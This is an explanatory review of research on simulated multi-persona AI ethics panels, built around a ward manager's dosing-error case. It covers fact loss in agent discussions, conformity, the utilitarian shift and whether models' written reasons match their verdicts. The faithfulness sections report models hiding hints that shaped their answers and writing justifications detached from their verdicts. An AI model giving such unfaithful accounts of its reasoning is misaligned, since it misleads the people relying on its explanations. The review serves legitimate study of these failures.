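A manager who would rather not report the dosing error could fill the panel with a union representative, a staff counsellor and a colleague who has been through a harsh inquiry. How well this works depends on how firmly the prompt fixes each member's view. Jang and colleagues ran debates between six simulated citizens and found that, on six of seven questions, the group ended up with a similar balance of opinion whether its members had all started on one side, all on the other, or evenly divided. But the citizens changed sides much less often when the researchers restated each one's starting position in one line.

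If the personas have loosely defined views, they may drift towards the model's default stance, and the choice of members matters less than it seems. If their prompts fix their conclusions, the choice matters a lot, but the user has more or less decided the votes in advance. ADEPT falls in between, because its files set out principles and off-limits arguments but not votes. Even so, a file that bars the deontologist from weighing one patient's life against another's makes that member unlikely to vote for Option 1.

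The manager may also influence the panel's decision without meaning to. In the study by Bai and colleagues, describing the chair's temperament, with no instructions about treatment or how to run the meeting, produced 57% of the autocratic persona's effect on decisions to operate and 76% of the avoidant persona's. A manager who calls the nurse "cautious" to make the discussion more lifelike may change the nurse's vote.

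Teachers may have good reasons to decide in advance what each persona will contribute. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a classroom discussion system with personas for care ethics, deontological ethics and pragmatic ethics. The researchers agreed on three general ideas that each persona should raise at every stage, which helps to ensure that students meet those ideas. If a ward manager set up a panel this way, it would be a mistake to treat the ideas as the panel's own findings.

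Choosing the list of options gives the user as much control over the outcome as choosing the panel members. In the case of the dosing error, a vote between "report" and "do not report" might split the panel, while a third option to "make a no-blame report" could attract votes from both sides. The third option might also win because each persona imagines a different version of it, as seems to have happened with Option 2 in ADEPT. Zohny suggests letting the personas amend the proposals and draft new ones, which would reduce the user's control over the options.

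The order of speakers can matter too. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas. The models had no expert personas. When they answered at the same time and then saw each other's answers, GPT-4.1 revised its verdict in at most 3.1% of dilemmas. But when they spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 and Gemini tended to conform to earlier verdicts. A model that rarely changes its verdict in one format can therefore be easily influenced in another, and the manager might get a different result by letting the lawyer speak first.

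A user can keep running the panel until it gives the desired answer. If a panel recommends not reporting in 20% of runs, a manager who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. Anyone who later saw only that transcript could not know about the other runs. The manager could guard against this by writing down the members, their order, the options and the number of runs beforehand, and keeping every result. Letting a colleague who leans towards reporting choose half the members would help even more.

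### Choosing the members of a human committee

The choice of members also matters on human committees, perhaps more than on simulated ones. Chandak and colleagues gave their 50 dilemmas to 20 physicians as well as to the models. On 21 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians supported the same recommendation. If physicians in general were split 55 to 45 on a case, a committee of five chosen at random and voting without discussion would side with the minority about 41% of the time.

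So a hospital can't dismiss simulated panels just because different members might have reached a different decision. But a standing committee has the advantage that its members were appointed before the case arose. The ward manager chooses the personas after learning who made the error, and possibly after deciding what to do about it. A real member can also ask for another option or point out that nobody has invited the patient, and the chair has to respond. A persona may raise the same points, but the manager can delete them and start again.

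The manager could imitate some of this by using a fixed list of roles for all cases, or by drawing roles from the list at random. Zohny proposes tools that suggest viewpoints missing from the panel, and peer review to check that each persona file represents its view accurately. A deontologist could correct the account of duty in the deontologist's file, but the hospital would still have to decide how many of the six votes should go to deontology.

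## What happens to facts and disagreement when simulated experts discuss

After choosing five roles, the ward manager has to decide whether the personas should discuss the case with one another. Suppose the manager adds the details missing from the earlier prompts, including the lookalike vials and the colleague's third double shift. After three rounds, the personas agree that the manager should report the error in a supportive way. This may be good advice, but if their later responses omit the vials, the manager could file a report that does nothing to prevent the next mix-up.

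*The Deliberative Illusion* measures how often discussion has this effect. It tracks what it calls factual attrition, the round-by-round loss of relevant facts, and stance homogenization, the drift towards agreement. The agents ran in separate calls and exchanged messages, but each was prompted to simulate a social media user rather than an expert.

### Counting the facts that survive

The researchers took 710 ethical cases from Reddit, choosing ones on which human judges disagreed. They added 1,044 news stories about disputed public issues. Each case went through the same steps:

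1. GPT-5 splits the description into atomic facts, which are short statements that each express one piece of information and make sense on their own. It then merges or removes facts until at most 15 remain.
2. GPT-5 marks a fact as critical if it could influence the answer to a yes-or-no question about the case, such as whether the author is wrong.
3. GPT-5 sorts the facts into four partial accounts. The accounts can overlap, but none contains every fact.
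4. Each agent receives one account and a starting answer, yes or no. It writes a post that argues for that answer and mentions all of its facts.
5. In each of three rounds, every agent reads posts by other agents and writes a paragraph with its updated view.
6. GPT-5 checks which facts each paragraph contains and which answer it supports.

An average ethical case has about 12 facts, of which GPT-5 labeled 7.6 as critical. These labels are somewhat unreliable. When human annotators saw two facts and picked the critical one, they agreed with GPT-5 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the "critical" facts that disappear may therefore not matter much.

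To measure retention, the researchers use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of facts in both of two sets by the number in at least one of them:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|.

In the paper's example, a woman has booked a holiday with her boyfriend, whose passport expired long ago. She is tired of reminding him to renew it, and plans to say nothing more and travel alone if she has to. One agent starts with facts 1, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10 and argues that she is wrong. After the third round, its paragraph contains facts 5, 8 and 9. The two sets share two facts (5 and 9) and contain seven different facts in total, so the agent's retention is 2/7, or about 0.29.

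Fact 8 lowers this score even though the agent learned it from the discussion. Without it, the score would be 2/6, or 0.33. Scores for individual agents therefore fall when an agent learns a new fact, which can make a discussion look more damaging than it was.

The score for the whole group is easier to interpret. Together, the agents start with all the facts, and the score is the share of those facts that appear in at least one later paragraph. In the passport case, it fell from 100% to 40%.

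Stance entropy measures how evenly the agents are divided. If p is the share of agents who answer yes, then

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A panel of five has an entropy of 0.97 if it splits three to two, 0.72 if it splits four to one, and 0 if it is unanimous, whichever answer it gives. The measure can't record intermediate positions, because GPT-5 has to label every paragraph yes or no. For example, the agent in the passport example ended up thinking that the woman wasn't really wrong but should give one last reminder.

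### How much the discussions lost

The table shows the share of critical facts that survived in the ethical cases when every agent could read all the others' posts. The agents in each discussion all used the same model.

| Model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.790 | 0.601 | 0.465 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.929 | 0.847 | 0.767 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.952 | 0.852 | 0.783 |

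The average case has 7.6 critical facts. By the end of the discussion, GPT-4.1's agents would retain three or four of them, and the other models' agents about six. Losses were larger on the news stories. The largest loss, about 72%, occurred when GPT-4.1's agents could read only a few neighbours' posts. The stances of GPT-4.1's agents also became less varied from round to round (measured by entropy), so they agreed more while mentioning less of the case.

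Some of this loss surely comes from brevity. A fact counts as lost when no paragraph restates it, and people in a meeting don't repeat the whole case each time they speak. The prompts also make some loss likely. The first requires a post that mentions every fact, while the later ones call for a single coherent paragraph in which the agents keep their facts as far as possible. GPT-4.1 also writes less than the other models. When the researchers asked each model to describe 100 news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 averaged 87 words, Qwen 133 and Gemini 146. But Qwen kept slightly more facts than Gemini despite its shorter summaries, so length can't be the whole explanation.

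In a control experiment, GPT-4.1's agents revised their own paragraphs three times without seeing anyone else's. On the news stories they lost 19.2 percentage points of the critical facts, compared with 67.8 points in a full discussion, so repeated rewriting accounts for less than a third of the loss. The one-paragraph limit could still be a cause of the rest, because an agent in a discussion has to answer several others within it. Giving the agents more space in the discussion would show how much the limit matters.

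The prompt for these agents' later rounds contains the question, the agent's previous view and the other agents' views, but not the original facts. Once every agent's paragraph has left out the passport's expiry date, no agent can recover it. The ward manager can usually recover an omitted fact, because the first message stays in the chat. If they notice that the vials are missing from an answer, they can ask about them and get a sensible reply.

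### Whether the missing facts change the verdict

The facts that remained were slightly more abstract than those that dropped out, averaging 2.73 versus 2.33 on a five-point scale. In the ward example, a general remark about working conditions would be more likely to remain than a mention of the third double shift.

The researchers also asked GPT-5 whether the surviving facts would seriously mislead a reader about the case. The answer was yes in 31% of the ethical cases after one round and in 64.5% after three. The number of surviving facts correlated only weakly with a misleading result (−0.26, or about 7% of the variance), so which facts go missing probably matters more than how many.

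A more direct test used 100 cases on which almost all human judges agreed and a single model with the full description had reached the same verdict. After a discussion, the agents' majority verdict was wrong in 19.2% of cases. Lost facts may not have caused all of those errors. The researchers had chosen cases that the single model got right, so a discussion could not improve on its verdicts. In the standard set-up, the agents also start with partial evidence, and some have instructions to argue for the wrong side. A vote among the same agents before they talked would show how many of the errors came from the discussion.

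The model's default stance seems to be part of the explanation. The researchers gave each model the full description without any discussion and compared its answer with the agents' final majority. The answers matched in 66–76% of the ethical cases, depending on the model and on who could read whom. Some of these matches could be chance, since two unrelated judges who each answer "no" 70% of the time would match in 58% of cases. Still, the agents had begun with opposed answers, and many groups ended with the answer the model gave alone. If the manager's panel starts out divided and then agrees to report the error, the agreement may owe as much to the default stance as to the arguments.

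Discussion can also fail to remove false claims. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5 wrote a plausible piece of misinformation about a news story, and one agent received it as evidence. GPT-4.1 identified every such piece as false when it had the full article, but in discussions between GPT-4.1 agents, 58.9% of the final outputs contained the misinformation. When a false claim appeared early, only 12.6% of discussions ended without it. False citations like those in the ADEPT debates might be just as hard to remove.

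### Facts that nobody mentions

An important fact may also never come up in the discussion. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this with hidden-profile tasks, which come from social psychology. Everyone in a group knows facts that favour a wrong answer, and each member also has private information. Members can identify the right answer only by combining what they know. In one task, a group must choose where to evacuate people. Everyone knows that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, but the private facts together show that the routes to the other two places are dangerous.

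Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents with the facts divided among them were right 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7%. The agents could use a fact once one of them mentioned it, but they seldom tried to find out what the others knew. Larger groups did worse. People had similar trouble on three of the tasks. They were right 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start.

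The ward manager's personas all read the same description, so for the manager the result is mainly a reason not to divide the case notes among them, for example by giving the staff rota only to the nurse and the drug chart only to the care ethicist. Dividing the notes might make the panel more realistic, but one request with all the notes would probably give better advice.

### Groups that accept more harm

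Discussion can also shift a group's moral judgement in a particular direction. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models a series of dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit several others. A utilitarian, the best-known kind of consequentialist, would accept the harm if it led to the greatest total welfare. Each model first rated alone, from 1 to 7, how acceptable the harmful choice was. Groups of two or three copies of the same model then talked for six rounds, with instructions to seek a consensus, and each copy gave a private rating afterwards. The copies had names but no expert roles.

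The groups accepted more harm overall, with an estimated effect of 0.31. The increase came from personal dilemmas (0.594), where someone has to harm the victim directly, for example by pushing them. Impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch, showed no significant change. Pairs (0.712) and triads (0.572) did not differ significantly.

These numbers are changes in log-odds, so an effect of 0.594 multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by e^0.594, or about 1.8. If a model alone had a 30% chance of rating a sacrifice 5 or higher, it would have about a 44% chance in a group. The effect ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, where it was significant only in triads, to 1.65 for Gemma 3.

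Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because discussion makes people more sensitive to consequences. The models' pooled results on one questionnaire fit that explanation, but the individual models differed. GPT-4.1's groups became more willing to break a moral rule when doing so had the best consequences. Llama 3.3's groups also became more favourable to some choices with the worst outcomes, which no utilitarian would recommend. The paper also states that groups became more impartial between people, but most of its estimates for individual models are in the opposite direction. The shift towards accepting harm is therefore better established than any explanation of it.

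The paper includes a full transcript of one discussion, which gives some idea of how a rating can rise. In the scenario, an enemy doctor will kill both of a parent's children unless the parent hands over one. The first agent rates handing over a child at 2, and the next ratings are 3, 4 and 5. Early on, the agents introduce relevant considerations, such as coercion and the psychological effects on the surviving child. After that, they mostly praise and repeat each other's analysis. One of them then raises its rating to 6, partly because a 5 might underestimate the complexity of the situation, although complexity is little reason to find an action more acceptable. The first agent's final private rating is 7.

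Emotion-classification software labelled 33% of the group arguments as expressing approval, compared with 12% of the solo arguments. The agents may have been approving of one another rather than of the harm, but the transcript suggests that courtesy and moral acceptance can increase together.

The presence of a group may not have caused the shift, because the solo models answered once while the groups had six rounds in which to elaborate. A fairer control would be a sealed monologue like the one Jang and colleagues used. If ratings rose just as much in the monologue, the cause would be repeated argument rather than the presence of other speakers.

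The dosing error is a much milder case, but reporting it could also harm one person, the colleague, for the benefit of others, the future patients. A panel that shifted as these groups did might accept that harm too readily. However, filing a report is more like flipping a switch than pushing someone, and the groups did not shift significantly on the impersonal dilemmas.

### Arguments that accumulate in the conversation

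The added text in a longer conversation can by itself change a model's moral answers. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety issues. Two models from different companies then debated each question for ten rounds, without personas, and answered it again. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers, DeepSeek V3.1 changed 44.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B each changed about a quarter. GPT-5's figure rose to 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with information.

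A changed answer may be an improvement, since people debate partly to discover their mistakes. The percentages don't separate changes caused by better arguments from changes caused by more insistent ones, but they do mean a panel's answer after ten rounds can be a poor guide to what the same model would have said at the start.

The researchers also had the models choose what to do, and treated these choices as a sign of an implicit position. After a debate, Claude's choices changed in 40.0% of cases, but its stated answers in only 24.9%. Stated answers tended to change early, while choices kept changing as the conversation grew longer. If the manager asks the panel for a recommendation and then has the same chat draft the incident form, it would be sensible to check that the form matches the recommendation.

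Answers can be much more stable, as GPT-4.1's were in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's simultaneous debates. The researchers told the models to look for the correct verdict and not to change sides merely to reach agreement. Even so, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from agreeing on 66.1% of the dilemmas to agreeing on 90.6%. Claude made most of the changes, revising its first verdict in 28.2% of dilemmas.

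The models' reasons converged along with their verdicts. The overlap between the values that the two models mentioned grew by 30–60% in debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, but by only 6–17% in debates that never reached consensus. A manager who reads only the last round would see two models that agree for similar reasons, with little sign that they had first disagreed.

### What carries over to a panel of experts

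None of these experiments used a panel of moral experts. Some of the conditions that made them useful as experiments also make them different from the ward manager's panel.

The agents in *The Deliberative Illusion* argued for yes or no because the prompt told them to, so those that dropped their starting answer weren't necessarily giving in too easily. An agent playing a deontologist has a principle to return to, which might make simulated experts slower to agree. But there is little reason to expect roles to stop the drift towards agreement. They tend to weaken over long exchanges, and they didn't prevent a loss of variety in Yao's discussions or a high rate of agreement among Cooper and Velásquez's stakeholder agents.

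The utilitarian shift is harder to extend to experts. A panel with a deontologist and a care ethicist could have someone arguing in every round against sacrificing the colleague, which the groups of identical agents did not have. But the deontologist might object once and then spend the later rounds praising the other experts' views. Researchers could test this by giving the same dilemmas to expert personas alone, in discussion and in sealed monologues.

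How many facts a panel loses probably depends most on whether each speaker can see the original case description. In a one-pass panel, the manager's description comes before every speech, so a later speaker can still use a fact that earlier ones ignored. In a separate-call panel, a later speaker can do this only if each new request includes the description again. If the manager pastes in only the other personas' last answers, the set-up is close to the one in which GPT-4.1's agents lost more than half of the critical facts.

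### Remedies in the design of the discussion

Independent first answers have the best support, including Kaesberg's results, but they are better for recording facts and disagreement than for preventing their loss during discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, the agents' separately written first posts contained practically every fact, yet the later paragraphs still lost many of them. The manager should therefore save the first answers and read them next to the final one. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, each pair of models disagreed on 34–47% of the dilemmas at first and on only 9–17% at the end, so someone who read only the final answers would have missed most of the initial disagreement.

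Shorter discussions preserve more facts, and they also did better in Kaesberg's tests. In the ethical cases, GPT-4.1's agents retained 79% of the critical facts after one round and 46.5% after three. But one round may be enough to change the verdict, and may preserve disagreement less well than facts, because the models that Geng and colleagues tested often changed their stated answers early.

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, agents told to be stubborn remained much more divided than agents without that instruction, but they kept hardly any more facts. The instruction also makes the remaining disagreement less informative, because an agent told not to give way will object to good arguments as well as bad ones. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest adding dissenting voices to counteract the utilitarian shift, but they did not test this. In Kaesberg's experiments, a single agent that challenged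 the group's final solution could detect wrong answers but could not directly improve them. Such a critic could prompt the manager to reconsider a decision without suggesting an alternative.

Groups that mixed models kept only slightly more facts than their members' separate results would predict. On the news stories, groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts after three rounds, compared with 35.7% for groups of three different GPT models. The researchers take this as a sign that diversity slows the loss of facts. But in single-model groups where every agent could read all the others, Gemini kept 64.8%, Qwen 71.5% and GPT-4.1 32.2%, an average of 56.2%. On this evidence, a manager who cares about facts would do better to pick a model that retains them than to mix models.

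Changing who could read whom also made little difference to the share of facts that Gemini's and Qwen's agents kept in the ethical cases (about one percentage point or less). GPT-4.1's agents kept more facts when everyone could read everyone (46.5%) than when each could read only a few neighbours (about 36%).

More structured discussions look promising, at least when the question has a right answer. Li and colleagues report that a simple communication protocol substantially improved their groups' results across several families of models. *Consilience* (2026) proposes a system that decides at each point whether to ask for missing evidence, clarify a disagreement, challenge an unsupported conclusion or end the discussion. In ethics it would be harder to know when to end the discussion, because a remaining disagreement may be reasonable.

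The researchers behind *The Deliberative Illusion* suggest shared evidence ledgers, which would keep a list of facts separate from the conversation, but they have not tested them. The manager could try a simple version by numbering the facts in the first message and adding this request at the end of the discussion:

Illustration 5, a ledger before the recommendation:

> Copy out the numbered facts from my first message. Next to each one, name the panelists who used it and say how it affects the decision. List any factual claims that were not in that message and mark them as unchecked. Then list the disagreements that remain, with the best reason on each side. Write the panel's recommendation last.

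This repeats the vials and the double shift just before the model writes the recommendation, which should make them harder to leave out. It also separates what the manager knows from what the personas have added. The model may still fill in the ledger carelessly, but the manager can check its list of facts against the first message in about a minute.

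## Do the written arguments reflect how the verdict was reached?

In the fifth illustration's ledger, the model writes how each fact affects the decision. For example, it might write that the lookalike vials led the nurse to recommend a report, because a report could get the labels changed. The manager can check that the vials are in the first message, but not that they influenced the nurse's recommendation. The nurse might have recommended a report even if the vials had looked nothing alike.

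Suppose the deontologist persona writes that the manager owes the patient the truth and must therefore report the error. One can ask separately whether a deontologist would argue this way, whether the argument is good, and whether it led the persona to recommend a report. The argument might be typical of deontology but weak, since filing a report and telling the patient are separate acts. It might also be a good argument that the model added to a recommendation it would have made anyway.

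A manager who counts the panel's votes, or wants to predict what it would recommend after the next error, needs to know what produced the verdict. This matters little if the manager only wants a list of considerations. Faithfulness is the degree to which the reasons a model writes are the ones that produced its answer.

### Arguing as a theory requires

*MOREBENCH* (2025) includes 150 scenarios that test whether models can reason within a named moral theory, with 30 for each of five theories. Kant's deontology, Bentham's utilitarianism and Aristotle's virtue ethics correspond to roles on the ward manager's panel. The others are Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives moral rules from what self-interested people would agree to for mutual benefit. The models gave single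 answers rather than panel discussions.

The researchers recruited 53 specialists in moral philosophy to write the marking schemes. Each criterion in a scheme covers one point and has a weight from −3 to +3. For the dosing error, a scheme for deontology might give +3 for recognising a duty of honesty to the patient and −3 for advising silence because the patient was lucky. A text scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse. Another model, GPT-oss-120b, marked the texts.

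The 14 models averaged 65.9 for deontology and 64.8 for utilitarianism, but 58.0 for virtue ethics and 56.7 for contractarianism. Scores varied more between models than between theories. For virtue ethics, they ranged from 27.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 74.7 for Qwen3-235B. The manager's virtue ethicist is therefore more likely than the deontologist to stray from its theory, and on some models it may hardly follow the theory. The test did not cover care ethics. Even a persona that follows its theory closely can reach different verdicts, as the consequentialist did in Zohny's two debates.

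Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *CLASH*, defined personas by their values instead of a theory. They collected 345 high-stakes dilemmas, mostly from medicine, business and journalism, and wrote 11 descriptions of a "Character A" for each. Models gave a single answer of yes, no or ambiguous to whether the character would find an action acceptable. Because the description fixes the right answer, the researchers could mark the models without deciding what anyone ought to do.

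The table gives the accuracy of four of the 14 models when the character recognised two competing values. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Model | One value has priority | Both values count equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.4% | 24.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.2% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 97.0% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-123B | 85.2% | 62.9% |

The models were good at applying a clear priority. But when a character was torn, GPT-5 and DeepSeek did worse than guessing because they usually picked a side. The manager's care ethicist might feel equally bound to the patient and the colleague, and a faithful portrayal would then be undecided. The ballot in the third illustration doesn't allow an undecided vote, and these results suggest that a model might pick a side even if it did.

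Lee and colleagues also described characters whose values had changed. When a character went from holding one value to being torn between values, the models were on average 43 percentage points less accurate about the new values than about the old ones. Lee and colleagues interpret this as trouble with changing values, but trouble with ambiguity may explain much of it, because nine of the 14 models did better on these characters than on those who had been torn all along.

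The models were more accurate when asked what a character would decide than when put in the character's place, so "What would a care ethicist recommend?" may work better than "You are a care ethicist". The Qwen and Llama models were also significantly harder to steer towards a value if they already preferred the opposing one. This effect was not significant for Mistral, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5, so personas far from a model's default stance may be more of a problem on some models than on others.

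### Whether the reasons are good

The main part of *MOREBENCH* has 1,000 scenarios and over 23,000 criteria, and does not assign models a moral theory to follow. The criteria cover whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, presents them clearly, explains how they bear on one another, helps the person to act, and avoids illegal or harmful advice. The researchers tested the models on half of the scenarios and mainly graded their thinking traces, the text that a reasoning model generates before its visible answer.

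On average, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm, 53% of those about identifying considerations, and 48% of those about how considerations interact. The paper's text gives 41.5% for the last figure, but its results for individual models average 48%.

This matters for a panel because adding roles mainly helps identify considerations, while the ward manager's difficulty is weighing them. A model can also mention moral theories without using them. In one trace, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote only "I should provide a balanced analysis that considers multiple ethical frameworks and practical solutions". A synthesis of five speeches can fail in the same way if it reports that the panel considered duty and compassion but doesn't explain why one should prevail.

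The marking schemes seem fair to opposite verdicts. For 30 of the cases, one group of experts wrote careful answers of about 500 words defending one conclusion, and another group did the same for the alternative. The two sets scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. Even a careful short answer therefore misses much of what earns marks, which makes the models' results look less poor.

Length is harder to correct for. A longer text has more chances to meet a criterion, and in three of the five model families the smallest model scored highest, possibly because it spelled out more of its reasoning. A five-voice panel would have the same advantage over a plain answer. All 14 models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the scores were almost unrelated to the models' results in mathematics, coding or general reasoning, so progress in those areas is weak evidence of progress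 in this one.

### How researchers test faithfulness

The manager could resend the prompt in the third illustration with its two options swapped, which doesn't change the ethics of the case. If the care ethicist's vote depends on the order, and the paragraph above the vote discusses only trust and vulnerability, that paragraph leaves out something that affected the vote.

Many faithfulness tests work like this. Researchers ask a question with and without a cue that shouldn't matter, such as a hint that points to one of the answers. They then count how often the written explanation admits the cue's influence:

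faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose explanation mentions the cue) / (all answers that changed because of the cue).

For example, if a hint changes 40 answers and 10 of their explanations mention it, the disclosure rate is 25%. Researchers also need repeated runs without the hint, because answers can change by chance.

Another kind of test changes the model's reasoning instead of the question. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. If removing the steps that supposedly led to an answer doesn't change it, the model probably didn't depend on them.

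The measurements of faithfulness that *Lie to Me* reviews vary widely. One study found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models, but it tested only general-knowledge exam questions with hints that invited the model to agree with the user. Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so a reader of its explanations could almost never have known when it had received help.

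The rate also depends on who or what judges whether an explanation mentions the cue, which is the subject of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026). If a simulated nurse writes that "others have made a fair case", one classifier might count this as admitting an earlier speaker's influence and another might not.

Puzzles and exam questions differ greatly from an ethics panel, but in a one-pass panel the previous speaker's verdict is an obvious cue. To test its influence, a researcher could reverse the consequentialist's recommendation, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and generate the deontologist's reply many times for each version. If the deontologist's verdict tended to follow the consequentialist's but the replies cited only duties, they would be unfaithful, even if their deontological arguments were sound.

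In ethics, researchers have more often tested whether a model's answer changes than whether its explanation gives the real reason for the change. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and found that very subtle changes to the labels in the prompt could alter a model's apparent moral preferences. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for a model to change one irrelevant detail of a dilemma, such as the weather or the time of day. Somebody still has to decide which details are irrelevant, since moving the dosing error from morning to evening might suggest to the panel that the colleague was tired.

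When a model produces a thinking trace, the panel's discussion may misrepresent the trace, and the trace may itself be incomplete. In *MOREBENCH*, models with better traces did not reliably give better final answers. The correlation was 0.47 with a correction for length and 0.21 without it, neither statistically significant. Commercial models often provide a generated summary instead of the trace itself, which puts the reader a step further from whatever produced the verdict.

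### When the verdict ignores the case

A model can also fail to respond to a detail that should change its answer. *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (Soffer, Sorin, Nadkarni and Klang, *NPJ Digital Medicine*, July 2025) tested several commercial models on slightly altered versions of well-known cases. In one of the original cases, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. The altered version stated that the parents had already consented, but many of the models still recommended overriding their refusal. Mount Sinai, the New York health system where two of the researchers work, describes the study in a press release.

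The reasons for that recommendation could have been excellent in the original case. A child's life is worth more than the parents' freedom to follow their religion on the child's behalf, and a doctor may have to act quickly. Someone who read only the answer would probably see nothing wrong with it. But the model most likely reached its verdict because the case resembled a famous one, and its written argument would not include that reason.

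The researchers also altered a riddle in which a boy and his father are in an accident, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother, which many people miss because they assume that surgeons are men. The altered version stated explicitly that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. People who fail the original riddle and models that fail the altered one both seem to rely on a familiar pattern.

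A similar test used clinical questions instead of ethical ones. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions where a clinician confirmed that this was now the only correct choice. The headline's conclusion may be too strong, because rejecting every other option is harder than recognising a correct one, for both people and models.

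Current models may no longer make the mistake about the transfusion, particularly now that the example is public. The manager can make a new change to the case, such as adding that the colleague has already reported the error. If the model takes this into account, the panel should discuss what remains to be decided, such as who tells the patient and how to support the colleague. If the panel still debates whether the manager should report, all five speeches address a question that the new detail has already settled.

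### Better arguments without better verdicts

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 to argue better, a possible way to improve its moral judgement. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic solver to check that no action could fulfil both of the competing duties. The model then took the role of a philosophical scholar and argued each dilemma from one of five theories, including deontology, virtue ethics and care ethics. The study is one of the closest to a panel's individual speeches, although the scholars never talked to one another.

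For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments. The same model then compared every pair in both orders, and the training rewarded the arguments that won. The model judged argument quality reasonably well. When it clearly preferred one of two human-written arguments, human raters had preferred the same one 78.5% of the time.

The table compares the model before and after training on tests that were not part of the training.

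| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model gave more definite and stable verdicts, but it was no better at resisting the narrator's side of a story and slightly worse at the only task with an answer key. It also used "must" and "should" more often, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. This change in style was much the same whichever ethical theory it argued from, and under Kantian prompts it used Kantian vocabulary less often than before. A panel written in this style could sound more convinced even if it hadn't considered the case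 any further.

Prompting alone can have a similar effect. When the researchers gave the untrained model four carefully chosen example answers, only 2.1% of its verdicts changed with the order of the options, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. They suggest that a model pushed to reach a verdict adopts the easiest premise, the one in the prompt. If so, asking a panel for a single firm recommendation may make it less likely to question the manager's description of the colleague.

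After the researchers trained only the model's visible answers, and not the thinking before them, the answers shared 35% less of their wording with the thinking. When they trained both, the overlap hardly changed. Shared wording is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, since an honest summary can use new words. But the researchers warn that training only the visible text could separate a model's justification from its verdict.

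The experiment used one small model, trained once for each version of the method, and no human readers checked the trained model's arguments. Larger models trained by an independent judge might behave differently. The result is still a good reason not to treat a panel's stability across runs as evidence that its verdict is sound. The manager could retell the dosing error from the colleague's point of view, with the same facts, and run the panel again. If the panel sides each time with whoever told the story, neither set of arguments fully explains its recommendation.

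### Voices that nobody asked for

However, some evidence suggests that disagreement in a model's text can help produce its answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, examined how the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B worked through 8,262 problems, mostly in logic, mathematics and science. The thinking traces often read like a discussion, with questions and answers, objections and changes of approach, although nobody had asked for one. The share of traces with questions and answers was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, a model without this kind of reasoning training, and the share with changes of perspective was 21 points higher. Both comparisons adjusted for the length of the traces.

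Kim and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the separate voices. In one chemistry solution it found five, including a sceptical checker. In transcripts of human debates without speaker labels, the same method attributed the words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. That is good evidence that it can separate real speakers. But those debates all had several speakers, so the test can't show whether a trace full of "wait" and "but" contains several points of view or one that keeps changing.

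Their experiment on a smaller model is more persuasive. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, some of which have a recognisable meaning. One feature was active on words such as "Oh!" in conversation. The researchers strengthened it while the model played a game that involved using arithmetic to reach a target number, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the feature in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

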